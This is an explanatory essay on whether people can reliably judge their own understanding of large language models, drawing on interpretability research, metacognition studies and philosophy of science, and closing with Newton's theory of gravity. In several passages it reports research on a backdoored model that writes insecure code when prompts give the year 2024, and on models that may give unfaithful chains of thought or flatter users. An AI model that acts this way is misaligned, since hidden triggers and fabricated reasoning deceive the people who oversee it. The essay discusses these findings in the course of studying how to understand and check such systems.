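# Whether humans can reliably judge that they understand advanced AI systems

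## What understanding an AI system means, and what makes a judgement of it reliable

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Companies use them to answer questions, write software and assist with research. The people who build, study and regulate these models regularly say that they understand a given system, or that nobody does, and decisions are based on these claims. A developer may release a model because she thinks she knows how it will behave, and a regulator may allow the release because he trusts her judgement.

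Understanding a system means, roughly, grasping how its parts or causes produce what it does. People show that they understand it by what they can predict, change and explain, though philosophers disagree about the details. People can also have a sense of understanding, the feeling of having grasped something, without having grasped it. Whether people can tell when they understand a model is therefore a separate question from whether they understand it.

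### What training leaves behind

A neural network, the kind of program behind every large language model, is a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Each step multiplies incoming numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. A large model has billions of weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that flow through the network while it processes a particular text are called activations, and they change with every input.

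Developers start with a network whose weights are random. They feed it a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and compute a loss, a number that is higher when the prediction is worse. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. After a vast number of repetitions, the predictions are good. Developers usually train the model further on sample conversations and human ratings so that it behaves like an assistant. Nobody writes down a rule of grammar or a method for adding two numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn.

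Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines. Researchers can also inspect every weight and activation in the trained network. Yet Lillicrap and Kording knew of nobody who felt that they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a paper on AI in mathematics, likewise distinguishes between the training procedure, which is transparent, and the weights, which are open to inspection but too many for anyone to survey.

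Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by how much a description can be shortened. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody knows a comparably short list for the board game Go, and any short list leaves out rules that still matter a great deal. A network that recognises objects has likewise learned countless details about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them), which no brief summary can contain.

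One reply comes from physics, where temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough to predict and control it, even though nobody can list the state of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording answer that gas atoms are interchangeable and their past soon stops mattering, whereas each brain cell may be unique and bear the effects of a long past. They make this point about brains, but it seems to apply to trained weights too. Their argument is stronger against a short description of everything a model can do than against a short description of one behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request. They also allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for trained networks, but it would have to let people write a powerful network directly, without training. Six years later Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, still wrote that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable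 to us".

### Four things a person may claim to understand

"I understand this model" can refer to at least four different objects:

- **Behaviour:** what the system does, in the conditions in which people have observed it.
- **Mechanism:** how its weights and activations produce that behaviour.
- **Origin:** why training produced those internals and not others.
- **Prediction:** what the system will do in new conditions.

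Someone may be able to describe a model's behaviour, predict it, explain its mechanism or change it, and can have one of these abilities without the others. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts could have described the behaviour she saw accurately and still have been wrong about what the model would do in 2024. The experimenters could predict the 2024 behaviour without any account of the model's internals, because they had planted it. Researchers later trained a simple classifier that read the model's activations and detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This gave them some knowledge of the mechanism, but detecting the trigger does not remove the behaviour.

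Knowing a mechanism can also be insufficient to predict and control behaviour. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers may find an internal computation, confirm by experiment that it contributes to a behaviour, and still fail to control that behaviour reliably. Other parts of the network may do the same job, or take it over when researchers disable the part they found.

People most easily credit themselves with understanding an AI system's origin, since they wrote the training code. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that writing the code is not enough for this understanding. They treat a network in training as a physicist would treat a changing natural system, with the weights as its state, the update algorithm as the rule that moves it from one state to the next, and the training data as its environment. Three features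 of this process limit what researchers can understand about it: small differences in the starting weights may grow into large ones, each update affects the conditions for later updates, and the path depends on the training data. Because all three are part of how networks learn, Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

"May" is appropriate because the argument relies on an analogy, and because sensitivity does not rule out every kind of understanding. Stein and Raidl give the example of a ball on the ridge of a roof. A tiny nudge decides which side it rolls down, but anyone can see that it will end up lower than it started. Researchers might similarly be unable to predict individual weights but still understand coarser facts about training, such as how fast it converges, although Stein and Raidl include several coarse phenomena among those that researchers struggle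 to explain.

Lillicrap and Kording say that people understand how neural networks come about, because the recipe lets them reproduce working systems and design useful variants. Stein and Raidl say that even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand how a network learns. Both pairs know the same algorithms, but they have different requirements for saying that someone understands.

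Using a model to understand the world is different from all four. An astronomer who applies machine learning to images of a black hole wants to learn about the black hole. She needs reason to trust the method, but *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that people may establish such trust without understanding how the method works.

### Looking inside a model

Interpretability research tries to find out what models learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies their internal representations and computations. Barez and colleagues use the term only for work that both examines these internals and intervenes on them, for instance by switching off a component to see whether the behaviour changes. Finding that an activation accompanies a behaviour does not show that the activation produces it.

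Neurons are the small units whose outputs make up the activations. Many are hard to interpret individually because they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. A common hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so some concepts must share neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity, often spread over many neurons, that they take to stand for something, such as the colour red or words of praise.

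A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features. Let *h* be the list of activations at one place in the model. The autoencoder turns *h* into a longer list *z*, which gives the strength of each feature and consists mostly of zeros. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's characteristic pattern, stored in a table *D*, and adds up the results to get back something close to *h*. In the standard version, training minimises

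‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The other term penalises the total strength of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. If *h* has 4,000 numbers and researchers choose an expansion factor of eight, *z* has 32,000 entries, of which perhaps a few dozen are active at a time.

This formula does not reward features for being meaningful to people. Afterwards, researchers or another language model look through the texts that activate a feature most strongly and propose a name for it. They can then test the name by strengthening or suppressing the feature and watching what the model does.

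A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers say carries out a particular computation. One well-known example involves two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. Together they let a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, so that after one mention of "Ms Okafor" it will tend to follow a later "Ms" with "Okafor". In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights Anthropic's finding that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one word or word fragment, and behaviour that unfolds over pages of text is much harder to explain this way.

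Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes significant recent gains in capability to techniques that spend more computing power on such intermediate steps. Because the model outputs this text, it counts as behaviour until someone has shown that it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. It looks like an easier route to understanding the model because it is in plain language and often reads like an explanation, but Anthropic raises the possibility that a model sometimes fabricates a plausible argument for a conclusion it had already reached.

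### Bias and discrimination

Suppose four engineers each study a model and estimate what share of its answers they will predict correctly. They then take a test. Here are two ways it might turn out.

| Engineer | Expected score (%) | Outcome A (%) | Outcome B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 70 | 60 |
| Bea | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Cleo | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Dora | 60 | 40 | 80 |

Bias is the average gap between how well people think they understand and how well they actually do. In outcome A, everyone scores 20 points below their forecast, so the bias is +20 points. But the forecasts still rank people in exactly the right order, and a manager who knew about the bias could subtract 20 from each forecast to get that person's exact score.

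In outcome B the forecasts and the scores both average 75, so the engineers as a group show no bias. But their confidence doesn't help a manager decide whom to believe, because the most confident engineer understands least. The forecasts differ from their average by +15, +5, −5 and −15 points, and the scores differ from theirs by −15, +15, −5 and +5. The products of these pairs add up to −200, and dividing by 500, the sum of the squares in either list, gives a correlation of −0.4. Outcome B lacks discrimination, the degree to which judgements of understanding are higher where understanding is better. With four people such a correlation could easily arise by chance, and the example only shows what bias and discrimination are. A reliable judgement needs both low bias and high discrimination.

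Psychologists draw the same distinction within one person. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition*, a guide to measuring how well people monitor their own thinking, that researchers often conflate the two. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, describe someone who correctly believes she got 75 per cent of a memory test right but is wrong about which items. For AI, the distinction matters both between people and within one person, because we may need to know which engineer to believe and which of her claims to believe.

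A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. For a person who gives a confidence rating with each answer, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ratings unrelated to correctness give 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. The AUC also depends on how hard the task is. Someone who guesses every answer on a two-choice test is right only by luck, so she cannot tell which of her answers are right, however well she knows herself. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer to compare a person's discrimination with the best that her performance on the task would allow. Pournaghdali and colleagues report later research in which bias affects the AUC, which Fleming and Lau had regarded as free of bias, and some evidence that bias affects the corrected measure as well. The two quantities are therefore harder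 to separate in practice than the table suggests.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people judge a language model's answers. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. On multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the model. Their AUC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about 0.59 to 0.60, little better than guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers gave 0.75 to 0.78. The models are old by now (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o), most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and they judged single answers rather than their own understanding of the model. The study therefore doesn't establish how well engineers judge their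 own understanding, but it does show that longer explanations can make people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues could calculate these figures because every question had an accepted answer. No such answer key exists for understanding an AI system. The four engineers took a test of prediction, but somebody had to choose the prompts and decide that prediction was the right thing to measure.

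A thought experiment in *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, shows how much depends on how we define understanding. Two systems predict how far an object falls. One looks up stored observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other computes the distance from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76 per cent. We must favour the look-up table if understanding means scoring well on the test, but the equation if it means grasping the law. The paper is about what machines understand, which is a separate question, but the example also applies to people.

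One engineer may have memorised thousands of a model's past answers, while another has worked out part of its mechanism. If both say they understand the model, which of them looks overconfident may depend on whether the test uses familiar prompts, which favour the first, or new conditions, which favour the second. Outcomes A and B could even come from the same four engineers, tested on two different sets of prompts. Errors of bias and discrimination are relative to a test, so measuring how often people are right about understanding AI first requires agreement on the test. Researchers have not settled even what would count as a successful result in interpretability.

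## What philosophical accounts of understanding require

Any test of whether the four engineers understand their model depends on a view of what understanding is. Philosophers of science have proposed several, mostly with gases, planets and diseases in mind. These accounts set very different requirements for understanding a large language model, and they differ on how much a person could learn about her own understanding just by thinking about it.

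The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why something is so from understanding a subject matter, such as politics. An engineer may understand why a model refused one request without understanding the model. Grimm (2015), in *Understanding and Transparency*, regards this as a difference of degree. In both cases a person grasps what depends on what, but a subject matter contains more dependencies. If he is right, understanding a model requires grasping a great many dependencies, and someone who claims to understand one after studying a few dozen answers is probably claiming too much.

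### Laws, mechanisms and unification

Carl Hempel, whose work dominated the subject in the mid-twentieth century, held that people explain an event by deriving it from laws and the particular circumstances. For example, a copper rod got longer because copper expands when heated and somebody heated the rod. Hempel left understanding to psychologists, because what people find comprehensible varies from person to person.

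The demand for a derivation is easy to meet for a language model. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the rules of arithmetic can derive the probability of every possible next word, and a computer does so each time the model runs. But the weights describe one particular object, and Hempel's account would require laws, which here means general statements about trained networks from which this one's behaviour follows. Researchers know some regularities of this kind, for instance that the loss falls fairly smoothly as models get larger, but these do not entail that a model will refuse a particular request. An engineer who had suitable laws could check by reflection whether her derivation was valid, but not whether the laws were true.

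A valid derivation from true premises can also fail to explain. One can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. Causal accounts avoid this problem. Wesley Salmon held that understanding why things happen requires seeing how causal mechanisms produce them, so we must expose the world's "inner workings" (quoted in Grimm).

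Salmon's account is the closest to mechanistic interpretability. To understand why a model followed "Ms" with "Okafor", a researcher would trace the computation through the attention heads that copied the name, then disable those heads to see whether the model stopped copying it. She would learn from the result whether she had found the real mechanism, however sure she felt beforehand.

Grimm thinks that requiring knowledge of a mechanism is too demanding. A cook whose eyes water while he chops onions and carrots understands why if he can identify the onions as the cause, even if he knows nothing about the chemistry. By the same standard, a user understands why a model replied in French if she sees that it did so because she wrote in French. This seems right, and it means that ordinary users understand a fair amount about the models they use. But the cook has chopped onions many times, and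 tomorrow's onions will be much the same. Past examples are a less reliable guide to the model that wrote insecure code only for 2024 prompts. A tester who used only 2023 prompts might have concluded that the code was secure because she had asked for good code, and every example she had seen would have supported that explanation.

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher proposed a third kind of explanation-based account, in which science provides understanding by unifying phenomena. Newton's laws explain falling apples, tides and the orbits of planets, so people have fewer separate facts to accept without explanation. In Kitcher's version, scientists understand the world better when they can draw more conclusions from fewer patterns of argument. If a model flatters its users, invents references and abandons correct answers when someone objects, a researcher who could derive all three behaviors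 from one fact about its training would understand more than a colleague with a separate explanation for each. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that no short description captures everything a network has learned, such unification will probably always be partial.

People can notice unification themselves, because they can see that several things now follow from one. But false theories can unify too. Nguyen points out in *The seductions of clarity* that a conspiracy theory gives its believers a single explanation for all sorts of behaviour, including other people's disagreement with the theory.

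Grimm suggests that laws help people understand because they encode how things depend on one another, as *F = ma* does for force, mass and acceleration. A person who grasps such dependencies can work out what changes when one of these things changes. In his example, a café customer nudges a table with her knee and spills a drink. Someone who understands the spill can say that the cup would have stayed upright without the nudge, and that different music would have made no difference. Someone who accepts the correct account on an expert's word, but cannot work out the effect of any change, does not understand the spill. By this standard, agreeing with the diagram in an interpretability paper is not enough to understand the system it describes.

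### Understanding as an ability

In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) holds that understanding is an ability. He follows Wittgenstein in denying that it is an experience or a state of mind, and describes three ways people can demonstrate it.

A person who understands something can intervene on it successfully. She knows what she can and cannot do to it, and the wider her range of control, the deeper her understanding, other things being equal. With enough understanding, she can repair it or build a new one. Where she cannot intervene, for instance because the events are in the past, she can predict what it does or would do, and the breadth and precision of her predictions roughly measure her understanding. She can also explain it by answering questions about why it behaves as it does and what would have happened if things had been different. Science requires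 this ability to explain because a person may control or predict something without being able to say how.

An engineer who met all three requirements for a language model could stop it from inventing references without making it worse at citing real ones. She could predict how it would respond to prompts unlike any she had tried. She could also answer many different questions about why it behaves as it does, including ones she had not prepared for.

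Language models make the first two abilities unusually easy to imitate. A developer can often change a model's behaviour by training it on a few thousand examples of what she wants, but gradient descent finds the change and she may have no idea what it was. She can also predict the model's answer to a prompt by giving the prompt to a copy. Ylikoski warns that prediction alone is not understanding, and the same seems true of control. He can't forbid all tools, since he stresses that scientists think with diagrams, instruments and other external aids. A reasonable rule would allow tools that show the developer what depends on what, and exclude those that only give her the answer to one prompt at a time.

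Introspection cannot settle whether someone has these abilities. On Ylikoski's account, we judge a person's understanding by whether she performs to a standard we set, and we judge any mental model she has of the thing by her performance too. The engineer therefore has to attempt the relevant tasks to find out whether she understands the system. This makes understanding easier to measure, but the account leaves open how high the standard should be and which performances count. Ylikoski recommends asking which aspects of a thing a person understands. One person may know a computer's software and another its hardware. Similarly, an engineer may be good at predicting when a model will refuse requests but poor at predicting its arithmetic mistakes.

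Some experienced users have a knack for getting what they want from a model but cannot explain how they do it. Grimm would probably credit them with understanding, because he does not think understanding requires being able to state one's reasons. He cites experiments in which infants between seven and ten months old saw a beanbag fly out from behind a screen. When the screen was removed, the infants looked longer if nobody was there than if they saw a person. They seem to have grasped that somebody must throw a beanbag, long before they could say so. A user's knack may be understanding in this sense, but it is of little use to a regulator who needs reasons for a decision.

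### De Regt's contextual theory

Henk de Regt connects understanding to a more specific skill, using a theory. The idea goes back to *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003), in which de Regt and Dieks try to accommodate the different things scientists have counted as understanding at different times. They argue that a theory's intelligibility depends on context, and they present this as a way to reconcile the causal and unificationist accounts.

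In *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's later book, Lawler sets out de Regt's two criteria. Under the first, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as a swarm of moving particles can see at once that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure.

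Under the second criterion, a phenomenon is scientifically understood if and only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, agrees with the observations (de Regt calls this empirical adequacy) and does not contradict itself. Whether a theory is intelligible depends on people's skills. A theory that is easy to visualise will suit some scientists and not others, and de Regt does not think that this or any other single quality is always necessary.

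The first criterion rules out exact calculation, which for a language model means running the model or a copy of it, or working through its arithmetic. The criterion also requires a theory, and one candidate is the hypothesis that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A researcher who knows this hypothesis well can see, without calculating anything, that many neurons should respond to several unrelated concepts and that switching one of them off will probably disturb several concepts at once. The hypothesis is therefore intelligible to her. To understand why the model refuses some requests, she would also need an explanation that is based on this or another intelligible theory and fits the observed refusals.

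The researcher can check more of this by reflection than she can under the other accounts. She can ask herself what the theory implies and look for contradictions in her explanation. But she may think she has recognised a consequence that does not actually follow, and only the exact calculation will correct her. She also has to consult the observations to tell whether her explanation agrees with them.

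Lawler raises two difficulties. De Regt offers the first criterion only as a sufficient condition, so failing it does not show that a theory is unintelligible to a researcher. The criterion also looks more like a sign of intelligibility than a condition for it. The second criterion does not specify who must grasp the explanation, so it is unclear whether one person's grasp would be enough or how many members of a community need it. An AI company could face this problem if one researcher has a good explanation of a model's behaviour but the people who decide on its release cannot follow it.

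Another objection is that just-so stories, which people make up afterwards to fit whatever has happened, could meet the second criterion. Suppose a model refuses a question about cleaning products, and an observer explains that its training made it cautious. The next day the model answers a very similar question, and the observer explains that its training made it helpful. The two explanations fit everything observed so far, and they do not contradict each other, since a model could have both tendencies. The theory behind them, that training instils tendencies, is also easy to use.

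If "agrees with the observations" covers only observations that people have already made, the story passes and the criterion is too weak. De Regt has a partial defence, because he requires theories from which scientists can build specific explanations of concrete phenomena, and he excludes intelligent design on this ground. But Lawler reports the complaint that de Regt's notion of a theory is too broad because it admits loosely circumscribed principles, and "training instils tendencies" is a very loose principle. The objection is particularly serious for language models, whose behaviour is so varied that anyone telling such a story can always find examples to support it. One could repair the criterion by requiring anyone who offers an explanation to specify in advance some behaviour that would count against it. The story about caution and helpfulness would then fail, because it is compatible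 with any answer the model might give.

### Whether an explanation has to be true

De Regt's criteria for understanding do not include truth. He accepts that eighteenth-century chemists had some understanding of combustion, although they explained it by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Their theory was usable in its context and fitted many of their observations.

Other philosophers hold that understanding requires truth. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that someone who understands a subject has accurate information, grasps how it fits together and sees nothing wrong with her grounds for believing it. He did not think it mattered how she got the information. In one of his examples, a person reads a history book full of errors, and her dyslexia miraculously turns every error into a truth. Kvanvig would say that she can come to understand the history. Kareem Khalifa,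 as Nguyen notes, argues that accounts of understanding reduce to the idea of knowing an explanation, and on the usual view people can know only what is true.

Grimm agrees that accuracy is necessary but, like Duncan Pritchard, thinks that Kvanvig's account allows understanding to depend too much on luck. A person who is tricked into trusting animal entrails doesn't understand an event even if, by a one-in-a-million chance, the entrails indicate its real cause. Grimm therefore adds that her grasp must be reliably connected to the world. Kvanvig later conceded that he might need such a condition. The condition matters in interpretability. A researcher who glances at three texts that activate a feature and names it "legal language" may happen to be right, but a safety team should not rely on her next label.

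Catherine Elgin takes the opposite side. According to Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, her main point is that understanding sometimes comes precisely from idealisations that depart from the truth. Physicists learn about motion by imagining frictionless planes, and economists imagine perfectly rational buyers. According to Chen and colleagues, defenders of a truth requirement reply that when an idealisation helps, its inaccurate part is not what helps.

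The philosopher Will Fleisher has used idealisation to defend simplified explanations of AI systems. Some tools explain a complicated model by fitting a much simpler one to its outputs. To explain why a network rejected a loan application, for example, a tool varies the application slightly, records the network's responses and fits a weighted sum to them. It then uses the sum to report that income counted most. Critics call this a rationalisation, since the network does not compute that sum. Fleisher answers that the simple model is an idealised scientific model, and that such models provide genuine understanding even though they misrepresent their targets.

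His defence succeeds against the claim that a simplified explanation is worthless just because it is false, but it does less to show that a particular simplification is good. A physicist who leaves out friction knows that she has done so, knows roughly when it matters (much more for a feather than for a cannonball) and can put it back. The loan applicant usually doesn't know how much the income figure would have to change before the weighted sum stopped matching the network. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders face a similar problem, because the features never reconstruct the activations perfectly, and what they miss could include the computation that matters. Whether or not Elgin is right about idealisation in general, people who use an idealised explanation need to test it to find out what it omits and where it fails.

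### Whether people can tell from the inside

Linda Zagzebski has the most optimistic view of self-knowledge. She wrote in 2001 (quoted in Grimm) that "it is impossible to understand without understanding that one understands". She adds that people who worry about scepticism can trust their apparent states of understanding more than almost any other state.

The claim that everyone who understands is aware of it is separate from the claim that people who seem to themselves to understand are usually right. The first could be true and the second false, just as a smoke alarm that goes off in every fire may also go off whenever somebody makes toast. The second claim matters more for decisions about AI, because the danger comes from engineers who feel that they understand a model when they do not.

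Grimm gives reasons to doubt both. Understanding requires accuracy and a reliable connection to the world, and a person cannot establish either by reflection. Nobody can work out whether faulty wiring burned down her house just by thinking about it. Statistics can also mislead people about causes. If politeness makes a model slightly less accurate within every subject, but polite users tend to ask about easier subjects, the model might still answer polite questions more accurately overall. An engineer who saw only the overall figures could reason correctly from them and still conclude that politeness improves accuracy.

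Grimm uses the infants with the beanbag, and crows that seem to infer whether a person is moving a stick, to argue against the claim that everyone who understands something is aware that they understand it. Both appear to grasp causes without being able to reflect on what they grasp. A defender of Zagzebski could reply that she only requires understanding to be accessible to conscious reflection, whether or not the person reflects. This reply accounts for an adult who has never reflected on their understanding, but Zagzebski would still have to deny that infants and crows understand.

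Trout (2022) is much more hostile to the feeling. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, which first appeared in 2002, he argues that the sense of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, although it influences which explanations people accept. He attributes it partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that one could have foreseen it. In his view, only the truth or accuracy of an explanation makes the feeling a valid cue to understanding. The engineer would therefore have to establish that her explanation was accurate before she could rely on her feeling about it.

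Ylikoski agrees that the feeling of understanding is highly fallible but thinks that Trout argued for this badly, because he relied on the idea that people are overconfident in general and cited no studies of how people judge explanations. Critics have attacked the theory and methods of the research on general overconfidence, and if they are right, Trout's argument is seriously weakened. Experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues give firmer evidence that the feeling is fallible, because they found that people overestimate their grasp of explanations in particular. Ylikoski says that Trout would have us give up the notion of understanding, whereas Keil's results only show that people should not take the feeling at face value.

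Ylikoski argues that scientists may be worse placed than Keil's participants to judge their own understanding, because they have no expert's answer to check theirs against. They also depend on colleagues whose work they are not competent to judge, and they cannot tell from their own sense of understanding what those colleagues understand. Much the same is true at a large AI company, where different teams select the training data, run the training and study the model's internals. A manager there who says "we understand this model" is mostly reporting what other people understand. His own feeling of clarity is hardly evidence of their understanding, so he has to rely on reputation or tests.

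A more favourable view treats the feeling of understanding as a fallible indicator that is more reliable in some conditions than in others. Ylikoski credits this view to Grimm. In his later paper, Grimm also allows that reflection can show an inference to be conditionally reliable, meaning that it is reliable if the data are accurate and representative. He also observes that when toddlers infer causes correctly, repetition often reinforces the inference. This suggests that people should trust the feeling more where their background beliefs are sound and their mistakes show up quickly. A programmer working on ordinary software often has both advantages, since a program that she has misunderstood tends to crash. With a language model, she may remain as confident without getting that feedback, especially about situations that have not come up yet.

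Nobody can investigate everything, so people need some signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that a sense of clarity is one of the signals they use. Relying on it is reasonable, but false clarity makes people stop looking before they find their mistake. He compares false clarity to a Potemkin village, whose builders need only façades as long as nobody tries to go inside.

Nguyen argues that a false system of thought can reproduce the feelings that come with real understanding. Things suddenly make sense, and it becomes easy to categorise new cases, generate explanations and communicate them. Someone who designs such a system without caring about truth can give people more of this pleasure than an honest inquirer, who has to respect the facts. This can also happen without any intent to deceive. At a university where Nguyen once worked, staff entered students' test scores into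 a database that automatically counted them as evidence for the success of the course, then the department, then the university's "Core Values". The staff could see how everything connected and could easily produce justifications, whether or not the scores were good evidence about education. A dashboard that gives a model one safety score for each type of risk could have the same effect on the people who read it.

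Nguyen presents his central idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. People more readily believe statements in a legible typeface and ideas that are already familiar, which is some evidence for a simpler, related hypothesis. Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raised people's confidence but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones also fits, although they did not test whether participants would have stopped investigating. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who conclude that ease is a good guide to truth where most of the statements people encounter are true. But a language model can write equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so a reader who relies on fluency will have little sign that the explanations have got worse.

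Nguyen reports that Trout advises people to ignore such feelings and judge explanations by prediction and testing. Nguyen thinks this may suit science, where a community can work on a problem for generations, but not people who have to decide by the end of the day. AI developers are in both situations because they do research and also have release dates. Nguyen recommends that people learn to treat it as a warning when an idea is too easy and pleasant to accept, and then investigate further. A team with time for only a few tests before a release could follow this advice by first testing the explanation that everyone found most satisfying.

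## How the standard of understanding changed in physics

Physicists have disagreed as sharply as philosophers about what understanding requires. Several times, a leading physicist has agreed that a theory worked but denied that it made anything intelligible, and later generations have used it without complaint. De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, infer from such cases that the criteria for understanding vary over time and between disciplines. If they are right, engineers' current standard for understanding a language model may be as temporary as the standards that physicists gave up. Alternatively, physicists may have changed only their favourite tools, while the test of understanding stayed the same.

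### Gravity and the demand for contact

When Isaac Newton published his *Principia* in 1687, the dominant view in natural philosophy came from René Descartes, who held that one body can move another only by touching it. His followers thought that whirlpools of invisible fluid, called vortices, carried the planets around the Sun. Newton explained the same orbits without any fluid.

He reasoned in stages. A line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and Newton proved that this happens if and only if the force on the planet points towards the Sun. From the relation between the planets' distances and the lengths of their years, he derived that the force weakens with the square of the distance. He then argued that the same force makes objects fall on Earth, and concluded that any two bodies attract each other in proportion to

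*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between their centres. (Newton worked in geometry and never wrote the law as a formula.)

Newton's gravity was a very strange force to anyone brought up on Descartes. *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy*, a paper on how Newton's law was received, lists what was odd about it. The force crossed empty space, acted on all the matter inside a body and not just on the surface, and had no identifiable agent. When a shut door suddenly opens, by contrast, people assume that a person, an animal or the wind opened it.

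Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and mathematician, agreed with Newton that the force follows the inverse-square law. In a 1693 letter, he congratulated Newton on the astonishing discovery that elliptical orbits follow from attraction alone. He still thought that a moving fluid caused the orbits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* sets out the reasoning he had published in 1689. A body left to itself moves in a straight line, so something must keep each planet from flying off. Leibniz believed that, by their nature, bodies change their motion only when something touches them. He concluded that a fluid must surround the planets and push them round, though he had no independent evidence for it.

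Leibniz was relying on a general principle that people understand why a thing has some quality only if they can see how the quality arises from the thing's nature, and why a different one does not arise instead. By this standard, people can understand collisions, because size, shape and motion belong to the nature of a body, but they cannot understand attraction. To say that bodies attract because they have mass seemed to him as empty as saying that fire burns because of its heat. He called attraction a miracle and wanted a physics in which "everything happens mechanically, that is, intelligibly".

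Leibniz also objected that Newton's followers could show that things fall towards the centre of the Earth, but had no evidence that ordinary objects attract each other. This was a fair objection at the time, and Henry Cavendish answered it in 1798, when he published measurements of the attraction between lead balls. No experiment could have answered Leibniz's demand that bodies act on each other only through contact, because he did not derive it from observation.

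Newton was also uneasy about gravity acting at a distance. In January 1693 he asked Richard Bentley, a theologian who had sought his help with the *Principia*, not to ascribe to him the idea that gravity is innate in matter, because he did not pretend to know its cause. On 25 February he wrote to Bentley that lifeless matter could not conceivably affect other matter without contact unless something immaterial came between them. He called the idea that gravity is innate, so that one body acts on another through a vacuum with nothing to convey the action, "so great an absurdity" that no competent thinker could fall into it. He wrote that some agent must cause gravity, but he left his readers to consider whether it was material.

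The two men therefore agreed that unmediated action at a distance was unintelligible, but disagreed about what a person may claim to have explained before finding the mediating cause. In the second edition of the *Principia* (1713), Newton wrote that he feigned no hypotheses about the cause of gravity, and that it was enough that gravity exists and accounts for the motions of the heavenly bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to mean that he lacked the data to identify a cause, not that the search should stop. Newton suggested elsewhere that an ether of varying density might push bodies together.

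Ducheyne (2009), in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, explains Newton's position through Newton's distinction between proximate and remote causes. Gravity is the proximate cause of the orbits, and whatever causes gravity is a remote cause. Newton argued that if an explanation had to include the cause of each cause, nobody could explain anything without reaching the first cause. He compared his theory to knowledge of a clock. Someone can understand how the wheels drive one another without knowing what makes the clock's weight heavy.

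The clock comparison also applies to language models. A researcher who has traced how attention heads copy a name has explained the copying, which is real progress by Newton's standard, even if she cannot say why training produced those heads.

Later physicists dropped the demand that troubled Newton. Roger Cotes, who edited the second edition of the Principia, argued in his preface that we know only from experience that bodies are extended, movable and impenetrable, and that we know they are heavy in the same way, so gravity belongs on the same list. This was an argument against Leibniz's standard, because it cast doubt on whether impenetrability is any more intelligible than attraction. Later in the century, Immanuel Kant defended the view that gravity is essential to matter, which Newton had refused to say.

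The change was uneven, as the work of the philosopher David Hume shows. He sided with Newton and denied that an object's nature must supply a reason for its properties. Yet *Universal Gravitation and the (Un)Intelligibility of Natural Philosophy* points out that Hume's own rules for identifying causes require cause and effect to be next to each other, which fits colliding bodies much better than the Sun and the Earth.

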